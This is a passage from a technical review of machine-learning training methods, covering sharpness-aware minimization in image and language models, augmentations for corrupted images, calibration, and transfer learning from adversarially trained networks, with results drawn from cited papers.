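Mixup achieves most of the same improvement with almost no extra computation, so ordinary training is a weak baseline here. SAM still beat Mixup at every noise level and came close to MentorMix, a more complicated method for noisy labels with a published accuracy of 81.0% at the highest noise level.

With 80% label noise, the method worked well only when ρ was chosen carefully. In a variant that retrains the network on its own predicted labels, the validation error was 21% at ρ = 0.05, but 73% at 0.02 and 56% at 0.1. Foret and colleagues chose ρ using correctly labelled validation images, which someone with a badly labelled data set may not have.

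### Does flatness explain the gains?

SAM's results on images are better established than the reason for them. Sharp minima can also generalize, so the simplest explanation, that flat minima generalize and sharp ones do not, cannot be right as it stands. Laurent Dinh, Razvan Pascanu and colleagues showed this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017). In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by some number and dividing the next layer's weights by the same number changes the sharpness without changing any output.

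Even in a network with two weights, solutions that generalize equally well can differ greatly in sharpness. Let the output be $w_2\max(0, w_1x)$, and train on a single example with input 1, target 1 and loss ½(output − 1)². Two solutions are $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and $w_1 = 10$, $w_2 = 0.1$. They compute the same function, so they generalize equally well. But the largest curvature of the loss is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which is 2 for the first solution and about 100 for the second. A weight perturbation of norm ρ = 0.05 can therefore raise the loss by about 0.0025 at the first solution and 0.125 at the second.

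Training may rarely produce such lopsided weights, so sharpness could still be a useful guide in practice, but the evidence is divided. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) compared 40 measures across many trained networks and found that a sharpness measure correlated best with generalization. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Maksym Andriushchenko, Francesco Croce and colleagues tested larger image models and fine-tuned language models, using measures that correct for rescaling, and found that sharpness did not correlate well with generalization. Sharpness mostly reflected training settings such as the learning rate, and in several cases the sharper models did better on data from a new distribution.

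SAM's behaviour also fits the theory poorly. The bound concerns a single perturbation for the entire training set, but Foret and colleagues split each batch between processors, and each processor computed a perturbation from its own *m* examples. Networks generalized better when *m* was smaller. Sharpness measured this way, called "m-sharpness", also predicted generalization better at small *m*, so some kind of sharpness may matter, but not the kind in the bound. Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why Is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, add that using a single perturbation for the whole batch does not improve on ordinary training unless the batch is small. The most effective version, 1-SAM, computes a separate perturbation for every example, which makes it more like adversarial training.

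A closer approximation to the worst case does not reliably help either. Foret and colleagues replaced SAM's single step with up to five steps of projected gradient ascent. On CIFAR-10, the error was 2.77% with either one step or five. On CIFAR-100, five steps reduced it only from 16.72% to 16.60%. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, offer a possible reason. SAM computes a gradient at the shifted weights but applies it at the original ones, so it does not directly lower the loss at the worst point. By plotting the loss around a network in training, they found that SAM's gradient points closer to the nearby high-loss region than the ordinary gradient does, though often inaccurately. In a simulation, more steps could make the direction worse. Their method, XSAM, searches for the direction explicitly, and it generalized better than SAM while taking almost no extra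 time. This is some evidence that avoiding nearby high-loss weights helps.

The flatness of the final minimum cannot explain SAM's gains under label noise. Baek and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong, and SAM's best test accuracy was 17 points higher than that of ordinary training. Accuracy peaked long before training reached a minimum, then fell as the networks memorized the wrong labels.

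To find the cause, they split the gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_\theta L = J(\theta)\,r(\theta)$$

The error signal *r* is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. The Jacobian *J* describes how the network's outputs respond to each weight. SAM normally evaluates both at the shifted weights, but one can also shift them separately:

| Training rule | Gradient |
|---|---|
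| Ordinary training | $J(\theta)\,r(\theta)$ |
| SAM | $J(\theta+\hat\nu)\,r(\theta+\hat\nu)$ |
| Shift in the error signal only | $J(\theta)\,r(\theta+\hat\nu)$ |
| Shift in the Jacobian only | $J(\theta+\hat\nu)\,r(\theta)$ |

In a linear model the Jacobian does not depend on the weights, so only the error signal can matter. There, 1-SAM multiplies the gradient of an example with margin *z* by

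$$\frac{1+e^{z}}{1+e^{z-C}}, \qquad C=\rho\|x\|_2$$

With *C* = 1, this factor is 2.5 for an example the model classifies correctly with a margin of 3, but only 1.03 for one it misclassifies by the same margin. Models tend to learn correctly labelled examples first, and SAM keeps those examples influential for longer, which delays the memorization of wrong labels.

Baek and colleagues saw the same reweighting in deep networks, but it contributed almost nothing to SAM's advantage. Applying SAM's perturbation only to the error signal brought marginal gains, while applying it only to the Jacobian kept nearly all of the advantage. For a simple two-layer network, they showed that perturbing the Jacobian acts roughly like a penalty on the last layer's weights and inputs. Adding only these two penalties to ordinary training recovered a large part of SAM's benefit in deep networks, without the second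 gradient computation that SAM requires.

Chen and colleagues also trace SAM's advantage to early training. They analysed a two-layer network trained on artificial images, each with one patch of signal and the rest noise. In *d* dimensions, ordinary training generalizes well only if the signal's strength grows at least as fast as $d^{1/4}$. They proved that a roughly constant strength is enough for SAM, because SAM limits how much noise the network learns at the start. This is hard to reconcile with Mastromichalakis's result on CIFAR-100, where leaving SAM out of the first 43 epochs did no harm. Several mechanisms may be at work, and early training may matter more when many labels are wrong.

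### Fine-tuning language models

Bahri, Mobahi and Tay (2021), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization*, applied SAM to T5, a family of Google language models, during fine-tuning. They computed the weight shift from only a quarter of each batch, which reduced SAM's extra training time from about 100% to 25%. Scores on the SuperGLUE language tasks improved at every size:

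| Model | Parameters | Ordinary fine-tuning | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 77 million | 67.7 | 68.4 |
| Base | 250 million | 75.3 | 78.5 |
| Large | 800 million | 84.3 | 84.6 |
| XL | 3 billion | 87.2 | 89.1 |

The gains range from 0.3 to 3.2 points with no clear trend. Bahri and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so some of the variation is probably chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect because SAM also improved every score on three sets of factual questions. The researchers also trained on between 2% and 80% of the data, and the relative gain was often largest at around 20%. This only loosely fits the idea that SAM acts as a regularizer, since a regularizer should help most with the least data.

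Mastromichalakis could not reproduce the benefit on RoBERTa-base, a smaller model than most of those in the T5 experiments. The average score over four GLUE tasks and five runs was 80.5 without SAM and 79.5 with it. Reducing ρ removed the harm but never produced a gain. The two sets of experiments used different models, optimizers and training lengths, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but they suggest that SAM does not reliably improve fine-tuning.

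### Why SAM can hurt pretraining

Pretraining is a harder test for SAM, because a model that reads each text only once has little chance to overfit. In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) trained language models on C4, a large collection of web text. Despite using twice as much computation, SAM usually gave a higher loss on new text than AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models.

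Their explanation begins with an approximation. For small ρ, SAM behaves much like training with a penalty on the size of the gradient:

$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\|_2$$

Since the gradient is the Jacobian times the error signal, a network can reduce this penalty by two routes. The functional route changes how the outputs depend on the weights and tends to make the function smoother. The logit route changes the error signal through the logits, the scores the network converts into probabilities.

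A model can look much flatter just by becoming overconfident, whether or not its answers are right. With two possible answers, the sensitivity of the error signal to the score (the logit) is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives one answer. This sensitivity falls from 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 to about 0.01 at *p* = 0.99.

Singh and colleagues measured how much each route contributed to the push towards lower sharpness. In vision transformers, the two contributions were similar in size for most of training, but in language models, the logit route accounted for nearly all of the push. The two contributions also tended to point in opposite directions, so following the logit route could undo progress on the functional one.

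They therefore removed the logit route. Their rule, Functional-SAM, shifts the weights only in the Jacobian:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,J(\theta_t+\hat\nu)\,r(\theta_t)$$

Baek and colleagues had tested nearly the same rule on images with noisy labels, using a separate shift for each example. The benefit came from the Jacobian in both settings, but shifting the error signal was harmless in the image experiments and apparently harmful in language models.

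Functional-SAM worked best together with preconditioning, which scales the shift for each weight in the same way that AdamW scales its steps. The table gives the loss on new text, where lower is better and the amount of training text grows with the model:

| Parameters | AdamW | SAM | Functional-SAM with preconditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 million | 3.69 | 3.71 | 3.63 |
| 43 million | 3.45 | 3.46 | 3.41 |
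| 118 million | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.10 |
| 1.2 billion | 2.63 | failed | 2.61 |

At 1.2 billion parameters, training with SAM broke down numerically. Functional-SAM remained stable and beat AdamW at every size, although its advantage shrank from 0.06 to 0.02.

This comparison used equal numbers of steps, but each step of Functional-SAM takes about twice as much compute. With equal compute, it would probably lose. In separate, shorter runs, Functional-SAM with preconditioning lowered the 118-million-parameter model's loss from 3.28 to 3.25. AdamW lowered it to 3.12 with roughly twice as much text, a gain about five times as large. A developer with more text would do better to train for longer.

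Developers who run out of text cannot do that, and Singh and colleagues expect larger gains when training repeats its data. The little evidence available for ordinary SAM suggests the opposite. Mastromichalakis trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters for 20 passes over the same 20 million tokens, and the loss was higher with SAM (5.20) than without it (5.01). With a 400-million-token budget, SAM lowered the loss by only 0.008 and took 73% more time. Nobody seems to have tested Functional-SAM on repeated data.

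The pretraining experiments give another reason to doubt that flatness alone produces better models. Among the 24-million-parameter models, the largest curvature was 10.6 with AdamW, 6.2 with preconditioned Functional-SAM and 2.7 with SAM. SAM's model was the flattest by this measure but had the highest loss. By the sum of all curvatures, Functional-SAM's model was the flattest, but SAM's was still flatter than AdamW's.

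### Pretraining for later changes to the weights

Sharpness matters more directly when developers change the weights after pretraining, as they routinely do. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights, and quantization rounds them to save memory. Both can damage what the model learned in pretraining.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, treat these changes as perturbations of the weights. If fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ, the pretraining loss rises by approximately

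$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa$$

where κ is the curvature in the direction of Δ. This is the same relation as in the earlier example with curvatures of 24 and 1, except that the perturbation now really happens.

Researchers pretrained models with 20 to 150 million parameters using either AdamW or SAM, then fine-tuned them on five data sets. SAM's pretraining loss was similar to AdamW's or worse. But among models that had learned the new task equally well, those pretrained with SAM had forgotten less. In the most striking case, 60-million-parameter models learned to write code after pretraining on 192 billion tokens. Pretraining loss rose by 0.5 for the model pretrained with AdamW and by 0.1 for the one pretrained with SAM.

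That model had read 3,200 tokens per parameter, while a common rule for efficient training recommends about 20. SAM's advantage was smaller after less pretraining, because models trained with AdamW became more fragile as pretraining continued. The advantage remained when Watts and colleagues compared models with equal pretraining loss, so it was not simply a result of SAM learning more slowly. Models trained with SAM also had lower curvature in the direction of fine-tuning. The evidence that flatness itself helps is therefore stronger here than for accuracy on new images.

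In a larger test, OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters that had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, was trained on 50 billion more with either AdamW or SAM. Using SAM only in this last phase adds little more than 1% to the total computation. Before any further changes, the average score on ten benchmarks was 43.2 with AdamW and 42.9 with SAM. After fine-tuning on MetaMath, a set of mathematical problems, the SAM model lost 31% less of its benchmark performance than the AdamW model. The loss was 22% smaller after fine-tuning on another mathematical data set and 35% smaller after fine-tuning on a set of instructions. For MusicPile, a collection of musical data, the paper's conclusion reports no improvement, although its results section describes gains on all four data sets.

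Quantization to 4 bits per weight lowered the AdamW model's average score from 43.2 to 38.9 and left the SAM model at 40.6. Measured from 43.2 for both models, the SAM model's drop was 40% smaller. Most of the difference comes from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, where the AdamW model fell from 44.0 to 21.6 and the SAM model from 42.5 to 35.2. On the other nine benchmarks, the quantized SAM model was only about 0.4 points better on average.

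For developers, this is a gain in ordinary performance, because people use models after fine-tuning and often after quantization. The gain would not show up in benchmarks of the pretrained model alone, where SAM would even appear slightly harmful.

SAM may not be necessary for this gain, however. In theory, gradient descent with step size η tends to keep the largest curvature near 2/η, so larger steps should lead to flatter minima. Watts and colleagues tested this on 60-million-parameter models with AdamW. Higher peak learning rates reduced forgetting and the damage from quantization, even at ten times the rate that gave the best pretraining loss. The learning rate usually falls at the end of training, and shortening this period from 20% of training to 5% also reduced forgetting. Both changes made the pretraining loss somewhat worse, as SAM often did, but neither needs SAM's second gradient.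 Watts and colleagues did not repeat these tests on the billion-parameter model, so it is unclear whether a better learning-rate schedule could replace SAM at that size.

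## Augmentations designed for corrupted images

Adversarial training and SAM search for the most damaging change, whereas most data augmentation crops or flips training images at random. Researchers developed more elaborate augmentations to help classifiers cope with noise, blur and bad weather, and some of these also raised accuracy on clean images.

Training a classifier on corrupted images tends to help mainly with similar kinds of corruption. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) tested a ResNet-50 trained with speckle noise, which multiplies each pixel by a random factor. Its error, scaled so that AlexNet scores 100, fell from 82 to 47 on shot noise and from 80 to 51 on Gaussian noise, two similar kinds of graininess. It fell only from 78 to 77 on motion blur and stayed at 66 on fog. Clean accuracy dropped by 0.3 points.

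### How AugMix works

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) tries to prevent this by making the training images more varied. It uses simple operations from AutoAugment, such as rotating, shifting and posterizing (reducing the number of colours). To keep the test fair, it leaves out any that resemble the corruptions in ImageNet-C, such as changes of contrast and brightness.

Several operations in a row can make a picture unrecognisable. AugMix therefore keeps the chains short and blends the results:

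1. Build three chains, each with one to three randomly chosen operations.
2. Apply each chain separately to the original picture.
3. Average the three results, using random weights $w_i$ that add up to 1.
4. Blend this average with the original, using another random weight *m* between 0 and 1.

$$x_{\mathrm{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x)$$

Suppose a pixel has the value 100 in the original image and 40, 160 and 100 after the three chains. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their weighted average is 88, and with *m* = 0.6 the final value is 95.2.

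Training makes two such versions of every picture and adds a consistency loss, which penalizes the network for giving the three versions different probabilities. If $p_0$ is the prediction for the original, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the predictions for the altered versions and $\bar p$ is the average of all three, the total loss is

$$L(p_0, y) + \frac{\lambda}{3}\sum_{j=0}^{2} \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p_j\,\|\,\bar p\,\big]$$

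The correct label *y* appears only in the first term, so the altered versions affect training only through the penalty for disagreement. Virtual adversarial training has a similar penalty, but it searches for the change that most alters the model's prediction, while AugMix uses random changes.

Hendrycks and colleagues added the components one at a time to a wide ResNet and measured its error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The error was 26.9% with ordinary training, 17.0% with a single random chain, 13.1% with several chains mixed, and 11.2% with the consistency loss added. Most of the improvement came from randomness. AutoAugment's optimized combinations, with the same operations removed, only lowered the error to 23.9%.

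On ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues found that AugMix raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.1% to 77.6% and lowered its mean corruption error (mCE) from 80.6 to 68.4. However, AugMix used about six times as much training compute as the standard recipe, because it trained for 180 epochs instead of 90 and its consistency loss processes three versions of each image instead of one. A version of AutoAugment with some operations removed reached 77.2% when it was also trained for 180 epochs, so AugMix itself may account for only 0.4 points of the 1.5-point gain in clean accuracy.

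### DeepAugment, PixMix and Patch Gaussian

DeepAugment, from "The Many Faces of Robustness", distorts pictures with damaged neural networks. It randomly zeroes, negates or otherwise scrambles parts of two networks, one that compresses and rebuilds pictures and one that increases their resolution. The classifier trains on the original pictures and a distorted copy from each network. This lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 60.4 and raised its clean accuracy from 76.1% to 76.7%. Adding AugMix lowered mCE further, to 53.6, but clean accuracy fell to 75.8%.

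Hendrycks and colleagues also compared augmentation to training on more data, using a larger network called ResNeXt-101. With DeepAugment and AugMix, its mCE was 44.5. This was better than the 51.7 for the same network pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures, roughly 1,000 times as much labelled data. On clean pictures, however, the pretrained network was more accurate, at 82.2% compared with 79.9% for the augmented one.

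DeepAugment did not always help on ordinary pictures from other sources. On photographs of shopfronts, with 200,000 training pictures, it raised the error from 27.2% to 30.5%, while AugMix lowered it slightly, to 26.6%. On clothing, with 48,000 training pictures, DeepAugment raised the score from 77.6 to 79.7 and AugMix raised it to 80.4. Both methods did better on the smaller data set, as expected of a regularizer, although the two tasks differ in many other ways.

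PixMix blends training pictures with fractals and with feature visualizations, which are synthetic images that strongly activate particular neurons. In up to four rounds, it adds or multiplies in either one of these images or an altered copy of the original. The label stays the same. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PixMix*, tested the ingredients on CIFAR-100:

| Training | Clean error | Error on corrupted pictures |
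|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.3% | 50.0% |
| Mixing with altered copies only | 19.9% | 34.1% |
| Full PixMix | 20.3% | 30.5% |

The fractals and visualizations, the new part of the method, made the network more robust but slightly less accurate on clean images. The gain in clean accuracy came from mixing images with altered copies of themselves, as AugMix already did.

Patch Gaussian, the simplest of the four methods, adds Gaussian noise only inside a random square of the image. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to combine the strengths of two existing augmentations. Cutout, which blanks out a random square, improved clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but did not make networks more robust to noise. Adding Gaussian noise to the whole image made them more robust but less accurate.

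The paper's title slightly overstates the result for ResNet-50, whose ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.4% to 76.0%. The larger ResNet-200 went from 78.6% to 78.7%, and its corruption error fell by about a tenth. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues conclude that clean accuracy improves when the model is large relative to its data set. AdvProp also helped most in roughly these cases. In object detection, Patch Gaussian raised the score on clean images from 33.2 to 34.2, while adding noise to the whole image lowered it to 29.3.

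### Measuring calibration

Several of these papers also measure calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Ordinary classifiers tend to be overconfident, especially on corrupted images. *From Snow to Rain* (2026), a study of augmentation for simulated bad weather, warns that classifiers trained only on clean data often stay highly confident when they are wrong.

To measure calibration error, researchers sort predictions into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions:

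| Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90% | 48 | 80% | 10 points |
| 40 | 60% | 26 | 65% | 5 points |

The model is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. The expected calibration error is the average gap weighted by group size, or 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points. The root-mean-square (RMS) version gives large gaps more weight and is √(0.6 × 10² + 0.4 × 5²), or about 8.4 points.

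A model can be well calibrated without being accurate. With ten equally common classes, a model that guesses at random and always assigns its guess 10% confidence has no calibration error. An augmentation can therefore make a model's confidence more trustworthy without improving its accuracy.

### Augmentations designed for accuracy

Other researchers developed augmentations to raise accuracy on ordinary images. Mixup blends two pictures and their labels, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets a label in the same proportions. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and weights the two labels by area. AutoAugment searches for the combinations of operations that give the highest validation accuracy. RandAugment picks the operations at random and tunes a single strength for all of them.

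The PixMix paper compares most of these methods on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 fine-tuned for 90 epochs. Lower is better in the last three columns, and the calibration errors are RMS values in percentage points:

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | mCE | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and flipping | 76.1% | 78.2 | 5.6 | 12.0 |
| *Designed for robustness* | | | | |
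| AugMix, no consistency loss | 77.2% | 71.0 | 4.5 | 9.2 |
| DeepAugment, one network only | 76.5% | 65.4 | 4.5 | 8.4 |
| PixMix | 77.4% | 65.8 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| Patch Gaussian, separate runs | 76.0% (from 76.4%) | 71.4 (from 75.3) | not reported | not reported |
| *Designed for accuracy* | | | | |
| Mixup | 77.3% | 72.7 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| CutMix | 77.1% | 77.8 | 6.2 | 9.1 |
| AutoAugment | 77.6% | 73.8 | 3.6 | 8.0 |

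The figures for Patch Gaussian come from its own paper, with that paper's baseline in brackets. Hendrycks and colleagues left out AugMix's consistency loss because it needs at least three times as much memory. Their baseline has the same clean accuracy as a standard ResNet-50 that hasn't been fine-tuned, so it may not have been trained for the extra 90 epochs. If so, longer training would explain part of every gain over it.

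AutoAugment has the highest clean accuracy in the table, and Cutout matched PixMix at 77.4%. The methods designed for robustness lowered mCE more, but Mixup and AutoAugment, which were not designed for it, still lowered mCE by 5.5 and 4.4 points. Higher clean accuracy probably doesn't explain much of this, since CutMix gained one point of clean accuracy and its mCE barely changed. AutoAugment may have benefited from operations that resemble the test corruptions.

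RandAugment is missing from the table, but the AugMix paper tested a similar method that chooses both the operations and their strengths at random. This method lowered mCE from 80.6 to 76.1 and raised clean accuracy by 0.3 points. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compared RandAugment with AugMix, PixMix and DeepAugment, and found that every method that kept some altered pictures close to the originals made networks more robust overall. An augmentation that changed the style of every picture, and so produced none close to its original, did not help.

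### Gains in both directions

More varied training images seem to help with both clean accuracy and robustness, so research on either goal will often advance the other. This makes it hard to describe the improvement in clean accuracy as spillover from robustness research. To measure what robustness research contributed, it is better to compare PixMix with the best method designed for accuracy than with cropping and flipping. PixMix beats cropping and flipping by 1.3 points, but in the table it is 0.2 points behind AutoAugment.

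Some combinations of augmentations provide better evidence of improved clean accuracy. Adding Patch Gaussian to AutoAugment raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 77.0% to 77.3%, with both versions trained for 180 epochs. On CIFAR-100, PixMix and CutMix each had a clean error of 20.3%, and using both lowered it to 19.9%, though AutoAugment alone reached 19.6%.

These methods also have mixed origins, since they drew on ideas and people from accuracy research before they produced any gains in accuracy. AugMix borrowed its operations from AutoAugment, and two of AutoAugment's developers, Ekin Cubuk and Barret Zoph, co-wrote the AugMix paper. Cubuk also worked on Patch Gaussian.

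Robustness researchers also select for clean accuracy. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues chose the most robust settings among those that kept clean accuracy above a minimum. The PixMix paper points out that practitioners may refuse a method that makes their models noticeably worse in ideal conditions. Published robustness methods are therefore probably better for clean accuracy than a random sample of robustness ideas would be.

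### Where augmentation harms calibration

Every augmentation in the table that was tested for calibration improved it on corrupted pictures, but Mixup and CutMix made it slightly worse on clean ones. Mixup's effect was much larger on CIFAR-10. Averaged over four networks in the AugMix paper, Mixup raised calibration error from 5.7 to 13.9 points on clean pictures and lowered it from 23.0 to 11.4 on corrupted ones. AugMix lowered both errors, to 3.6 and 8.5.

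Mixup's blended labels probably explain this pattern, because they train a network to avoid full confidence. This makes it underconfident on easy, clean pictures but offsets the overconfidence networks usually show on corrupted ones. Mixup does not help with every kind of unfamiliar picture, though. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, it raised the calibration error from 19.7 to 44.6.

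Mixup can also interfere with ensembles. Because the networks in an ensemble disagree on difficult pictures, their average prediction is less confident than their individual ones. This usually improves calibration. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, expected Mixup to improve it further, but the two reductions in confidence added up to too much. These are their results on CIFAR-100 for four networks that share most of their weights, with expected calibration error in points:

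| Training | Clean accuracy | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 81.85% | 2.8 | 19.1 |
| Ensemble with Mixup | 83.12% | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| Ensemble with selective Mixup | 83.02% | 2.3 | 8.9 |

On CIFAR-10, Mixup raised the ensemble's calibration error on clean images from 1.8 to 6.4 points. Label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct label to all the others, had a similar effect when applied strongly. On ImageNet, Mixup raised the error only from 2.0 to 2.1, so the problem may be much smaller on large data sets.

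Wen and colleagues developed the selective version in the bottom row to remedy Mixup's damage to calibration. After each epoch, it compares confidence with accuracy for every class and applies Mixup only to classes on which the model is overconfident, which tend to be difficult ones such as cats and dogs. This removes the damage to calibration and keeps nearly all of Mixup's accuracy.

Wen and colleagues argue that AugMix combines safely with ensembles because it does not alter labels, but their results only partly support this. In an ensemble of four separately trained networks, AugMix lowered the calibration error on clean images from 0.78 to 0.59 points for CIFAR-10 but raised it from 2.1 to 5.1 for CIFAR-100. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) got better results by giving each network a different augmentation and mixing in some unaltered images, which improved both calibration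 and accuracy.

### Models pretrained on web images

Augmentation is still a dominant approach in research on corrupted images, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), but most of the experiments above trained networks on ImageNet or smaller collections. Current vision models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of web images, many of which are blurred, noisy or heavily compressed, so training on them may provide some of the same benefit as AugMix.

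They also make the benefit harder to measure. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that ImageNet-C no longer tests unseen damage for these models, because their training data contain similar pictures. High scores may show only that a model was trained on similar corruptions. The paper introduces a replacement with six highly artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures. Scores varied far more between models on this test than on ImageNet-C, and the best models matched or beat the best human observers.

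Augmentation can still help when developers fine-tune a pretrained model on a small data set. *InstructMixup* (2026) reports the accuracy of two such models on bird species and car models, with and without AugMix. CLIP learned from pictures and their captions, and DINOv2 from pictures without labels:

| Pretrained model | Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Birds | 79.97% | 80.63% |
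| CLIP ResNet-50 | Cars | 87.10% | 88.54% |
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | Birds | 88.64% | 88.82% |
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | Cars | 88.30% | 88.51% |

The gains for DINOv2 are not much larger than the reported variation of about 0.1 points. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) reports a larger gain from a newer augmentation, which chooses what to alter based on which parts of a picture the model relies on. It raised a CLIP model's accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes from 89.50% to 92.74%. Accuracy under Gaussian noise rose by a similar amount, from 72.76% to 76.72%, so most of the improvement was not specific to damaged pictures.

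Augmentation also remains useful during web-scale pretraining, mostly in simple forms. *Perception Encoder* (2025) found it still important after training on billions of samples, especially for unusual scenes. It used heavy cropping, horizontal flips and random changes of brightness and saturation. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes a system trained on 15 billion samples with similar operations, and with added blur because the images it processes are often blurred or compressed.

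## Transfer experiments: do robust models learn more reusable features?

Transfer learning reuses a pretrained network on a new task. Adversarially trained networks classify ImageNet photographs less accurately than ordinary ones, but they are often better starting points for other image tasks. The advantage is largest on small, low-resolution pictures and mostly disappears when developers retrain the network on plenty of data.

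### Fixed features and fine-tuning

The last layer of an image classifier works on a list of numbers, called features, that the earlier layers compute from the picture. In ResNet-50 there are 2,048 of them. A fixed-feature experiment tests how useful these numbers are for a new task:

1. Train a network on ImageNet.
2. Remove the last layer and freeze all the other weights.
3. Run the new task's pictures through the network to get their features.
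4. Train a linear classifier on those features.

Full-network fine-tuning starts from the same ImageNet weights but updates all of them on the new task. It usually gives higher accuracy, but it is a weaker test of the original features because training can replace them.

Before 2020, researchers generally expected networks with higher ImageNet accuracy to transfer better. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested 16 networks on 12 data sets and found that ImageNet accuracy correlated with transfer accuracy at 0.99 for fixed features and 0.96 for fine-tuning. But four common training choices, including label smoothing and dropout, changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point, yet together harmed fixed features about as much as switching from the best of the 16 networks to the worst. The harm was much smaller after fine-tuning. So even in ordinary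 training, ImageNet accuracy did not fully measure how reusable a network's features were.

### Robust networks on twelve tasks

Adversarial training is a stronger exception to the rule. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained four networks on ImageNet: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, and two versions of ResNet-50 with layers two and four times as wide. They trained each network normally and also adversarially, with ℓ2 perturbation sizes from ε = 0.01 to ε = 5. A perturbation with ε = 3, spread evenly over an image, changes each pixel value by about 2 on the 0–255 scale.

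For each of 12 target data sets, the experiments used one set of random seeds to choose the best architecture, training settings and ε, then measured accuracy over ten trials with different seeds. This keeps a lucky run from being mistaken for a gain, although the robust models still had nine perturbation sizes to choose from for each architecture.

| Target data set | Fixed features, ordinary | Fixed features, robust | Fine-tuned, ordinary | Fine-tuned, robust |
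|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| Cars | 44.54% | 51.35% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.02% | 58.80% | 63.90% | 64.97% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 90.01% | 92.54% | 94.85% | 95.67% |
| Birdsnap (birds) | 48.40% | 50.75% | 75.90% | 76.41% |
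| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.87% | 85.16% | 86.54% | 87.92% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |
| Textures | 70.32% | 70.38% | 76.11% | 77.05% |

With fixed features, the robust networks gained 5.2 points on average, but more than half of that came from the two CIFAR datasets. Without those datasets, the average gain was 2.7 points. After fine-tuning, the average gain was 0.8 points with the CIFAR datasets and 0.5 without.

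The ties on Cars and Aircraft are unsurprising, because no kind of ImageNet pretraining helps much on those datasets. Kornblith and colleagues got 92.7% on Cars with a network trained from scratch and 93.3% with the same network pretrained on ImageNet.

Some of the smaller gains may not come from robustness. On Food and SUN397, the three narrower networks gained at most half a point with fixed features at any ε. Nearly all of the improvement came from the widest network, which was already 4.2 points better on Food and 2.8 points better on SUN397 at ε = 0.01. A perturbation that small, spread evenly over a picture, changes each pixel value by less than a hundredth of the smallest step an 8-bit file can record. Training against it seems unlikely to matter so much, and it had little effect on the narrower networks. The ordinary version of the widest network may have been unusually weak. The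 CIFAR gains do not depend on that network, since ResNet-50 improved from 57.9% to 79.4% on CIFAR-100.

Salman and colleagues trained every network for 90 epochs and did not compare robust and ordinary networks at equal computation. Because their attack took three steps, the robust networks used about four times as much computation as the ordinary ones. The extra computation may matter less here than it did for AdvProp, because many people can reuse one pretrained network, and Salman and colleagues published theirs.

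### Accuracy, robustness and resolution

Salman and colleagues suggest that accuracy and robustness each help transfer, but that adversarial training increases one at the expense of the other. To separate the two, they trained six more architectures with ε fixed at 3. Among these robust networks, ImageNet accuracy again predicted accuracy on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning, with an R² of 0.97, compared with 0.79 for ordinary versions of the same architectures. (R² is the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for.)

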